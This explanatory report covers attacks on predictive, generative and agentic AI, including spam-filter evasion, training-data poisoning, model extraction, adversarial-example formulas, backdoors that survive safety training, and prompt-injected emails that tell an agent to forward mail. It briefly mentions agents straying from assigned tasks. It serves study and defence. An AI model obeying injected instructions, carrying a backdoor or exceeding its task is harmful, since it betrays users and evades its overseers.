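# Security vulnerabilities shared by predictive, generative and agentic AI systems

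## Three kinds of AI system and the parts that can be attacked

A modern AI system learns its behaviour from data during training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. This gives attackers additional ways to interfere. They can corrupt the data, look for inputs on which the learned behaviour goes wrong, or question the trained system until its answers reveal its training data. Researchers call the study of these attacks and the defences against them adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 on one preprint server.

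Cryptographers can prove that certain methods are secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quoted the judgement that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences.

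Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into two classes. Predictive AI assigns a label or a score to an input. Generative AI produces new content, such as the text a large language model (LLM) writes. An AI agent is a generative model in a program that lets it call software tools, keep a memory and take actions over several steps.

### One mail system in three versions

A company that runs its own mail might at first want only a spam filter. Staff label old messages as spam or legitimate, and a training program adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers it uses to score messages, until the scores match the labels. The filter then scores each incoming message, and those with high scores go to the junk folder. The filter retrains each week on new mail because spammers change their wording.

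The company later adds an LLM from another firm, which summarizes each message the filter lets through in three lines for the recipient. The LLM learned first by predicting the next word in a huge quantity of web text, and then from a much smaller set of sample answers and human ratings. The company does not train this model. It writes a standing instruction, called the system prompt, and a program inserts the message after it. For long threads, the program also fetches older messages from the archive and adds them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

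Finally, the company lets the system act. A program calls the same LLM in a loop. The model's output names a tool, and the program runs it and puts the result in the next prompt. The tools search the mailbox, look up suppliers, send replies and pay invoices. The agent keeps notes between sessions, such as suppliers' bank details.

| Version | Training data | Model | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Old mail. Staff label it, but strangers wrote most of it. | A small classifier on the company's server. Outsiders reach it only through a vendor or a break-in. | Incoming mail. Anyone with an address can send input; few outsiders see a score. |
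| Summariser | Web text, sample answers and ratings. Anyone who publishes a page may contribute. | An LLM from another firm. That firm, and whoever hosts the file, can alter it. | The prompt. Every sender writes part of it; only staff see the summary. |
| Agent | The same as for the summariser. Senders can also influence its archive and notes. | The same LLM, with plug-ins from further suppliers. | Messages, web pages and tool results. Senders and site owners supply input, and replies and payments go back out. |

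Outsiders' influence is easiest to overlook in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large campaigns against Google's Gmail in which attackers sent millions of e-mails to corrupt the spam classifier so that later malicious mail would pass. Attacks through web text are less direct. Publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

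### What attackers want and what they know

An attack on integrity makes a system produce the wrong output. For example, the filter passes a forged invoice, the summary omits a warning, or the agent pays the wrong account. An attack on availability makes the system slow or useless. A spammer who gets enough ordinary business vocabulary into the filter's spam training examples will push real mail into the junk folder, and staff will eventually switch the filter off. An attacker can disrupt the summariser more quickly by sending a message that tells the model to carry out a long, pointless task before it answers.

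Privacy has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech, covering both the people whose records were used in training and the model's own parameters, which security engineers would normally discuss under confidentiality. The remaining goal, misuse, is to get around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model, for instance to make the company's summariser draft fraudulent letters. Cisco, which employs two of the taxonomy's co-authors, treats misuse as unique to generative AI and the other three goals as common to both classes. Earlier editions called misuse "abuse". Vassilev told SC Media, for its article *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits.

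Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters. A gray-box attack assumes partial knowledge, and a black-box attack uses only queries to the system. The spammer outside the company normally has only black-box access. But if the company had downloaded an LLM with public parameters, anyone could study an identical copy, although the system prompt would still be secret.

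Keeping a model secret gives only partial protection, because attacks built on one model often work on another, a property called transferability. Researchers got e-mail past the commercial protection system of the security firm Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and using what they learned from the copy against the real system. Vassilev and colleagues report that this demonstration led to no attack in the wild. They also defend white-box testing, which assumes full knowledge of the model, even when no real attacker would have that knowledge, because it measures a system against the worst case.

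### The main attacks

Evasion means changing an input while the model is in use so that it gives the wrong output. The spammer misspells some words and adds harmless ones until the score drops below the threshold. An input altered in this way, often very slightly, is called an adversarial example.

Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from or later consults. An attacker can poison the filter by sending mail that will enter its weekly retraining. A single message that plants a false bank account in the agent's notes may be enough to poison the agent, without any retraining. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern, the trigger, later sets off. The attacker therefore needs some control over both the training data and the later inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor poisoning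 is the only class of attack in the literature on predictive systems that requires both.

Two attacks work by querying the model. Model extraction rebuilds a model, or part of it, from its outputs. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the records it uses, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below a fixed threshold. An attacker could use this on the company's filter to find out whether a particular letter to a law firm was in the archive.

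The LLM adds another weakness because it receives the company's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's form input as a command. In prompt injection, a third party exploits the single stream by placing instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. An e-mail might contain an instruction to forward other messages to an outside address, or to send copies of itself to everyone in the contact list. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to break its developer's rules.

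Supply-chain compromise starts with a dataset, model, software package or plug-in that the company gets from others. A supplier may offer a model that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both fine-tuning (further training for a specific job) and safety training. The model file may also be dangerous. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) lists five common storage formats, including Python's pickle and those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, that can let a file run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. A scanner may catch that code, but it will not catch a backdoor in the model's parameters, because inspecting those numbers does not show how the model behaves.

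### Three senses of "shared"

A weakness can turn up in the filter, the summariser and the agent for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Different systems may be vulnerable for the same reason. The summariser and the agent both mix instructions with strangers' text, and all three versions learn their behaviour from data that outsiders can influence. Knowing the shared cause helps a defender predict where untried attacks could occur, but not how they would work. For example, the misspellings that get spam past the filter will not make an agent pay an invoice.

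Different kinds of AI system may be open to the same attack technique. HotFlip was developed to alter text and fool language classifiers, and some automated jailbreak searches derive from it. These searches look for a string of text that makes a chatbot begin its reply with agreement. In this case, testers of one kind of system can borrow tools from the other, but only experiments can show whether the defences also transfer.

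Systems can also share a vulnerability because they contain the same component. The summariser and the agent call the same LLM, so a backdoor in that LLM is present in both, and replacing the model removes it from both. This kind of sharing has grown with generative AI, because developers build many applications on a few large models. Predictive systems can be affected too. If the company replaced its old filter with the LLM and asked it whether each message was spam, the task would still be predictive, but a message could now carry instructions to the filter.

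Some reused components do not involve machine learning. A file format that runs code when a file is loaded, for example, is an ordinary software flaw that endangers both classifiers and LLMs.

### NIST's index as a first map

To establish a common vocabulary, NIST issued a draft taxonomy (NIST, 2019), replaced it with a new draft in 2023, and published the finished report in January 2024. The March 2025 edition added an index that gives attacks fixed numbers. According to Vassilev's slides, these numbers allow precise references and help companies build products that check compliance.

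The index has two lists, one with fifteen distinct attack numbers for predictive AI and one with thirteen for generative AI. Five numbers appear in both. The table shows those five and the attacks whose absence from one list matters most.

| Attack | Number | Goals in the predictive list | Goals in the generative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 013 | Availability | Availability, integrity |
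| Backdoor poisoning | 023 | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
| Targeted poisoning | 024 | Integrity | Integrity |
| Membership inference | 033 | Privacy | Privacy |
| Model poisoning through the supply chain | 051 | Supply chain (its own heading) | Supply chain (its own heading) |
| Evasion | 022 | Integrity | Absent |
| Model extraction | 031 | Privacy | Absent |
| Prompt injection by a third party (NIST: "indirect prompt injection") | 015 | Absent | Availability, integrity, privacy |
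| Hostile prompts from the user, including jailbreaks (NIST: "prompt injection") | 018 | Absent | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |

Four of the five common numbers are forms of poisoning, and the fifth concerns traces left by training. This makes sense because both kinds of system learn from data, so attacks on the learning apply to both even where their outputs have nothing in common.

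A shared number covers a broad family of techniques. In the classic backdoor on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small patch to some training pictures and changes their labels. In an LLM, the trigger can be a phrase that works as a universal jailbreak. Membership inference can be the whole attack against a classifier, but against an LLM it has served as one step in a larger attack. Researchers had the model generate a lot of text, then used membership inference to pick out passages from its training data.

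The index's omissions are less reliable than its matches. Its generative list leaves out model extraction, but the report's chapter on generative AI includes it in a diagram and describes how researchers recovered a layer of commercial LLMs through queries. The list also omits evasion, which NIST's announcement names among the attacks on generative AI. The report's predictive chapter on evasion includes a chatbot attack that replaces a forbidden word with a picture made of typed characters. Numbers 016 and 017, which identify ways of disabling a system through injected prompts, appear in the text but in neither list. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has noted an error on page x, where the index begins.

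The omission of prompt injection from the index's attacks on predictive systems is easier to justify, because a conventional spam filter follows no instructions that a message could override. Researchers dispute how new the attack is, however. The index gives little information about the causes and components that vulnerabilities share. Under number 051, it lists both predictive and generative systems as able to receive a poisoned model, but a company would have to check its own inventory to learn whether it uses the same model file in both.

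The report has no separate list for agents, only a short section. It says that agents are open to attacks on generative models and that their tools increase the potential harm, since a hijacked agent may run code or send data out. NIST has since begun to treat agents separately. For example, its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) list control overlays (sets of security measures) for agents, LLMs, prediction and classification. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for evidence on agents that meet hostile data, agents built on poisoned models, and agents that harm security with no attacker present. The last group falls outside a taxonomy of attacks because it involves no attacker. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans a separate document on highly capable agents that stray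 outside their assigned task during training and evaluation.

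## 2004–2012: Spam filters

Most learning methods assume that the data a model is used on will come from the same source as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning* (2010). Future mail isn't available for training, so a spam filter is trained to minimize errors on old mail, which is sensible as long as new mail resembles it. Spammers have a strong incentive to make new mail different, and they can rewrite their messages after learning which ones get blocked. If a filter retrains on incoming mail, they also write part of its next training set.

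Between 2004 and 2012, before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) became the usual approach, researchers exploited both openings in spam filters and similar classifiers. They also showed that an outsider could reconstruct much of a filter by sending it test messages.

### A filter worked by hand

A linear filter gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total exceeds a threshold.

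The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, has this form. It estimates from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It is called naive because it treats the words as independent evidence, multiplying together the ratios of these two frequencies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the weight of a word *w* is log [P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate)].

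Suppose a filter's threshold is 2 and a sales message contains three words typical of spam, with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. The message scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds four words common in office mail, each with a weight of −0.5. The score falls to 1.5 and the message passes, with the sales pitch unchanged. This works because each word adds the same amount to the score regardless of its position or the words around it. A single word with a weight of −2 would have had the same effect, so a filter that gives a few words large negative weights is easier to fool.

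### Guessing the good words

The spammer still has to find out which words have negative weights. Paul Graham, the programmer who did most to popularize Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers would fail at this because the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job, which differ for every recipient. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were trying to add good words without success and that his filtering rate was still above 99.7%.

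John Graham-Cumming, of the open-source filter POPFile, presented a test of the idea at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts that he first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then sent 10,000 such messages to one user, each with a web bug, a remote image that shows the sender that a message has arrived. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words, and found a small set that would get a spam message through. He considered the attack impractical because a mail program that blocks remote images cuts off the feedback.

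In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post that February, Graham-Cumming (2004) described collecting the uncommon words that appeared near his e-mail address on public web pages. His filter treated about 40% of them as purely legitimate. This method worked less well than the 10,000 messages, but it weakened Graham's argument more because it took less effort and needed no feedback.

Opinion at the time tended to follow commercial interest. Graham-Cumming noted that two vendors of non-Bayesian filters claimed that adding words to spam helped it evade filters, while a vendor of a Bayesian filter claimed that it did not.

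Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues took a more theoretical approach in "Adversarial classification" (2004), treating filtering as a game. They calculated the spammer's best response to a given filter and adjusted the filter in advance to counter it. They assumed the spammer knew everything about the original filter but did not know about the adjustment.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, called those assumptions unrealistic and measured what a less informed spammer could do. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail in the training data as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

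| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Spam scores rise | Spam scores rise | None |
| The commonest words in Usenet postings | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words common in ordinary text but rare in spam (best source for each filter) | 112 | 149 | None |
| The first good words that testing turns up | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
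| The best good words that testing turns up | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random words backfired because so many spammers were already using them that an arbitrary dictionary word had become a mild sign of spam.

To run the tests, the spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message and changes the first into the second a word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam. The resulting message barely counts as spam, with a score of, say, 2.1 against the threshold of 2. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one by one. Any word that gets the message past the filter must have a negative weight.

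The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but it was much more vulnerable to a spammer who could send test messages, because some of its weights were very large. Lowd and Meek set both filters to misclassify 10% of legitimate mail, which is more than most users would accept. This probably made the filters look more secure than they would be in practice, since they were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%.

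Lowd and Meek considered giving inconsistent answers to test messages, but a spammer could repeat each test and average the results. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. The best-word attack cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on mail that included the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The experiment did not cover a spammer who then switches to new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that "we assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

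### Recovering the weights

Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), examines how many test messages an attacker needs to learn enough about a linear classifier to defeat it with little effort. The number depends on whether the attacker can change the inputs by small amounts.

Suppose an attacker can query a linear spam filter and has an input that scores 1.5 against the threshold of 2. If raising one feature by 0.25 is just enough to flip the verdict, that feature's weight is 2. If a second feature has to rise by 0.5, its weight is 1. The attacker does not know that the gap to the threshold is 0.5, but the gap is the same for both features, so the test reveals that the first weight is twice the second. The ratio is enough, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can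 find every weight to any chosen precision this way, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This attack is a form of model extraction, which researchers used against commercial prediction services about a decade later.

Words in a message are harder for an attacker to work with because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The attacker can still find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes. The attacker starts with a message that passes, undoes every unnecessary difference from the spammer's ideal text, and then replaces pairs of changes with single ones until no further replacement works.

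On the Hotmail filters, the search usually came much closer to the smallest possible number of changes than the guarantee required. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, half of the successful runs came within about 17% of that minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The typical run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the search to 1,000 words reduced the number of queries to between 9,000 and 25,000. The search could not start in 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict.

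An attacker can therefore evade a filter without fully extracting it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended this result from linear filters to classifiers whose blocked or allowed region is convex (has no dents). Attackers could again achieve near-optimal evasion without reconstructing the boundary between the two regions.

### Classifying the attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a general classification of attacks on learning systems in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and later extended it. It makes three distinctions, which together give eight classes of attack. An attack is causative if it influences the training data, or exploratory if it only exploits a trained model. It violates integrity if it lets hostile input through, or availability if it blocks legitimate input. It is either targeted at a particular input or indiscriminate.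 The table shows how the first two distinctions apply to a spam filter.

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: the mail system fails its users |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages made from the same words, so that the filter learns to accept them. | An attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail. |
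| **Exploratory** | The spammer disguises a message to get it past the existing filter. | An attacker floods an inbox with unwanted replies. |

Researchers now call causative attacks poisoning, and evasion is a type of exploratory attack. Unlike NIST's current taxonomy, the classification does not include attacks on privacy, such as membership inference.

### Poisoning the training mail

Lowd and Meek recommended retraining as a defence, but *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that retraining also exposes a filter to poisoning.

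Early attempts to evade spam filters had little success. Graham-Cumming tried to dilute a filter's record of spam vocabulary by sending it messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) instead tried to get legitimate mail blocked. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and assumed that an organization periodically retrained it on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and the filter always learned the attack messages as spam, which was the correct label.

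SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that does, then smooths the result. Scores run from 0 for legitimate to 1 for spam. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate messages has a score before smoothing of 0.04% / (0.04% + 0.4%), or about 0.09. If an attacker adds 100 spam messages that each contain the whole dictionary, the word occurs in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2%, and its score rises to 2% / (2% + 0.4%), or about 0.83. The score of a more common word, found in 10 spam and 500 legitimate messages, would rise only from 0.02 to 0.18. The attack therefore does the most harm to rarer words, which Graham had expected to protect each user's mail best.

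Nelson and colleagues ran the attack on a public collection of real e-mail. They added 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%. When the attack messages used a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the 1% figure is somewhat misleading because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

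A focused attack tries to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message, such as the competitor's name and products. Nelson and colleagues used 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. They report this as 16% of the training mail, but it is about 6%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the 20 targets.

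Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards any message that causes many more mistakes on a set of test mail. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary-attack message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, wrote on the SpamBayes mailing list that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand. But RONI failed against the focused attack, because a message that harms only one future e-mail does not noticeably increase mistakes on the test mail.

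A second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. This stopped legitimate mail from being classed as spam, but nearly all spam was then classed as "unsure".

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) calculated malicious training examples instead of designing messages by hand. A support vector machine (SVM) draws the boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as possible, and only the training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. The attack copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. It then calculates which small change to the example would increase the classifier's errors fastest, makes that change, updates the classifier and repeats until the errors stop growing. Researchers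 soon applied this kind of gradient-based calculation to the inputs of neural networks.

Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each run. In the runs they illustrate, adding one image, about 1% of the training set, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random image had a much smaller effect, although results varied widely between runs because the training sets were so small. The method also worked on an SVM with a curved boundary, but they showed this only on artificial data.

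The experiment gave the attacker more power than a spammer would have. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, though they suggested that similar data might work instead. The attacker also chose the label of the added example, whereas a spam filter usually gets its labels from its users. A spammer would also have to write a real message that produces the calculated features. The SpamBayes attack avoided these difficulties because its messages were plain text and correctly labeled.

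## 2013–2020: Altered inputs and image classifiers

The gradient calculation that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used for poisoning also works on the inputs of a trained model. The gradient measures how quickly the model's output would change if each number in the input increased slightly. Lowd and Meek's spammer had to test a filter one word at a time, but an attacker with the gradient needs only one calculation to find which way to change every feature. In 2013, one group used this method against malware detectors, and another used it to study how neural networks behave.

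### Malware and ostriches

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper later put online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but anyone can append new objects, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The attack starts with a working malicious file and follows the gradient to lower its score, adding keywords up to a fixed limit. It continues after the score falls below the detection threshold, because a defender could catch a file that barely passes by adjusting the threshold.

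With the classifiers set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the calculation to pull the file towards the keyword counts of known legitimate files, and the attack on the networks became much more successful. Designers of image classifiers later repeatedly mistook a missing gradient for security.

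Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. For an image *x* and a chosen wrong label *l*, they searched for a change *η* that minimizes

*c*‖*η*‖ + *J*(*x* + *η*, *l*)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term is the size of the change. The second is the network's error measured against the wrong label, which is low when the network gives that label. The constant *c* sets the balance between them, and the method tries different values of it. One result was a photograph of a dog that the image classifier AlexNet labelled an ostrich, although people could see no difference from the original. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different structure or different training data.

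### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks misclassify slightly altered images because the networks are too linear. Researchers had first suspected that the networks were so nonlinear that they had pockets of error near ordinary images.

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker changes every input by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering the others. Each change adds 0.001 to the model's weighted sum, so together they shift it by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.03. Changes of size *ε* to *n* inputs with an average weight of size *m* shift the sum by *εmn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than *ε*. A colour photograph of 224 by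 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the same weights and changes would shift its sum by about 150. Adding good words to spam works in the same way, but a reader can see them.

A deep network is not linear overall, but designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that the gradient could therefore stand in for the weights. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the change as

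*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters, *y* is the correct label, and ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Every pixel moves by exactly *ε* in whichever direction increases the error. The method needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a search for each image.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black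 and white.

According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), this linear account contrasted sharply with the view then forming that nonlinearity made networks vulnerable. Later measurements contradicted part of the linear account. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so the account implies that an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack can still succeed if the slope changes at each boundary but keeps roughly the same direction. The formula therefore remained in use even though its original justification was too simple.

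### Taking many small steps

The fast gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the starting image, which may be misleading further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Here *L* is the error, *α* is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. If a pixel starts at 100 out of 255 and may change by up to 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. A step that takes it to 109 is cut back to 108.

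In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested whether the PGD search gets stuck at poor solutions. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but these produced nearly the same error, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there could be a few images with much larger errors that gradient methods would rarely find.

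### Why attacks transfer

Biggio and colleagues also tested transferability on their malware detectors. They trained a substitute model on just 100 files labeled by the target, and attacks built on it worked only slightly less often than attacks built with full knowledge of the target. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, notes that substitutes also help against decision trees, which have no gradient, because the attacker can build the attack on a substitute that has one.

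Altered inputs transfer only partially between models, and the rate depends on the models. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a hardened one, which they had trained on altered images. Examples generated from the ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the hardened one, while examples generated from the hardened network caused 40.9% on the ordinary one.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained transfer by what networks learn from their training data. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker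 has made the worst allowed change to each image. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network also uses features that are useful but not robust, and two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose a random target class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and then recorded the target as its correct label. To a person, the photographs would look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat. A new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing.

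In a stricter version, every photograph from a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently answer wrongly. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. It must have learned to do so from patterns in the alterations that people do not notice and that occur in ordinary photographs too. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five kinds of network on the relabelled set. Those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks designed for another network.

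Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, built examples that do not transfer to other models and from which a network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features are less strange than they look, because they respond to small patterns that occur together with recognizable ones. But to the extent that fragile features are real, a defender cannot remove them without losing information that helps the model classify ordinary images.

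### Road signs, glasses and a malware scanner

In these experiments, the attacker fed a file directly to the model. An attack through a camera has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the limits of the printer used to make the altered image.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues printed patterns on paper and attached them to eyeglass frames. They calculated each pattern from several photographs of the wearer, avoided abrupt changes of colour, and used only colours that their printer could reproduce. A face recognition system identified one male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

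Both groups had full knowledge of the classifiers they attacked, and the road sign group had trained its own. The results show that alterations can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but not how often such an attack would succeed against a complete driving system, which also uses maps and sees a sign many times.

In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber analysed Cylance's commercial antivirus program, which used a machine-learning model to score files, and found that the model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. The firm's researchers appended text from the game to malicious files, which still ran as before. The program then let through all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and released a fix.

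This attack needed no gradient. It resembled the good-word attack on spam filters, but used text from a game instead of office vocabulary. Most of the research literature focused on imperceptible changes, but these matter less to someone hiding malware, since nobody looks at the file.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to attract wide attention. The developer trains one network on labelled images and a second on the first network's class probabilities. During training, both networks divide their internal class scores by a large constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The developer removes this division when the second network goes into use. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method withstood both the fast gradient sign method and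 an iterative attack.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a distilled network was no more resistant than an unprotected one, and explained why distillation had seemed to work. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 10 and 8, which convert to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Distillation makes the scores much larger. If they become 1,000 and 800, the second probability is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The calculated error and its gradient are then also zero, so the gradient no longer shows the attacker how to change the image. Carlini and Wagner shrank the scores again before calculating the gradient and made two other small changes to a standard attack. They got the distilled network to give a wrong label of their choice for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

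Their follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), presented stronger attacks and recommended two tests for proposed defences. The first is to attack the defended model directly with a powerful attack. The second is to build high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended model and show that they do not transfer to the defended one. A defence that only hides the model's gradient will usually fail the second test, because the attacker can use another model's gradient. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images.

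*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named the problem and examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images.

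Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, and each calls for a different attack:

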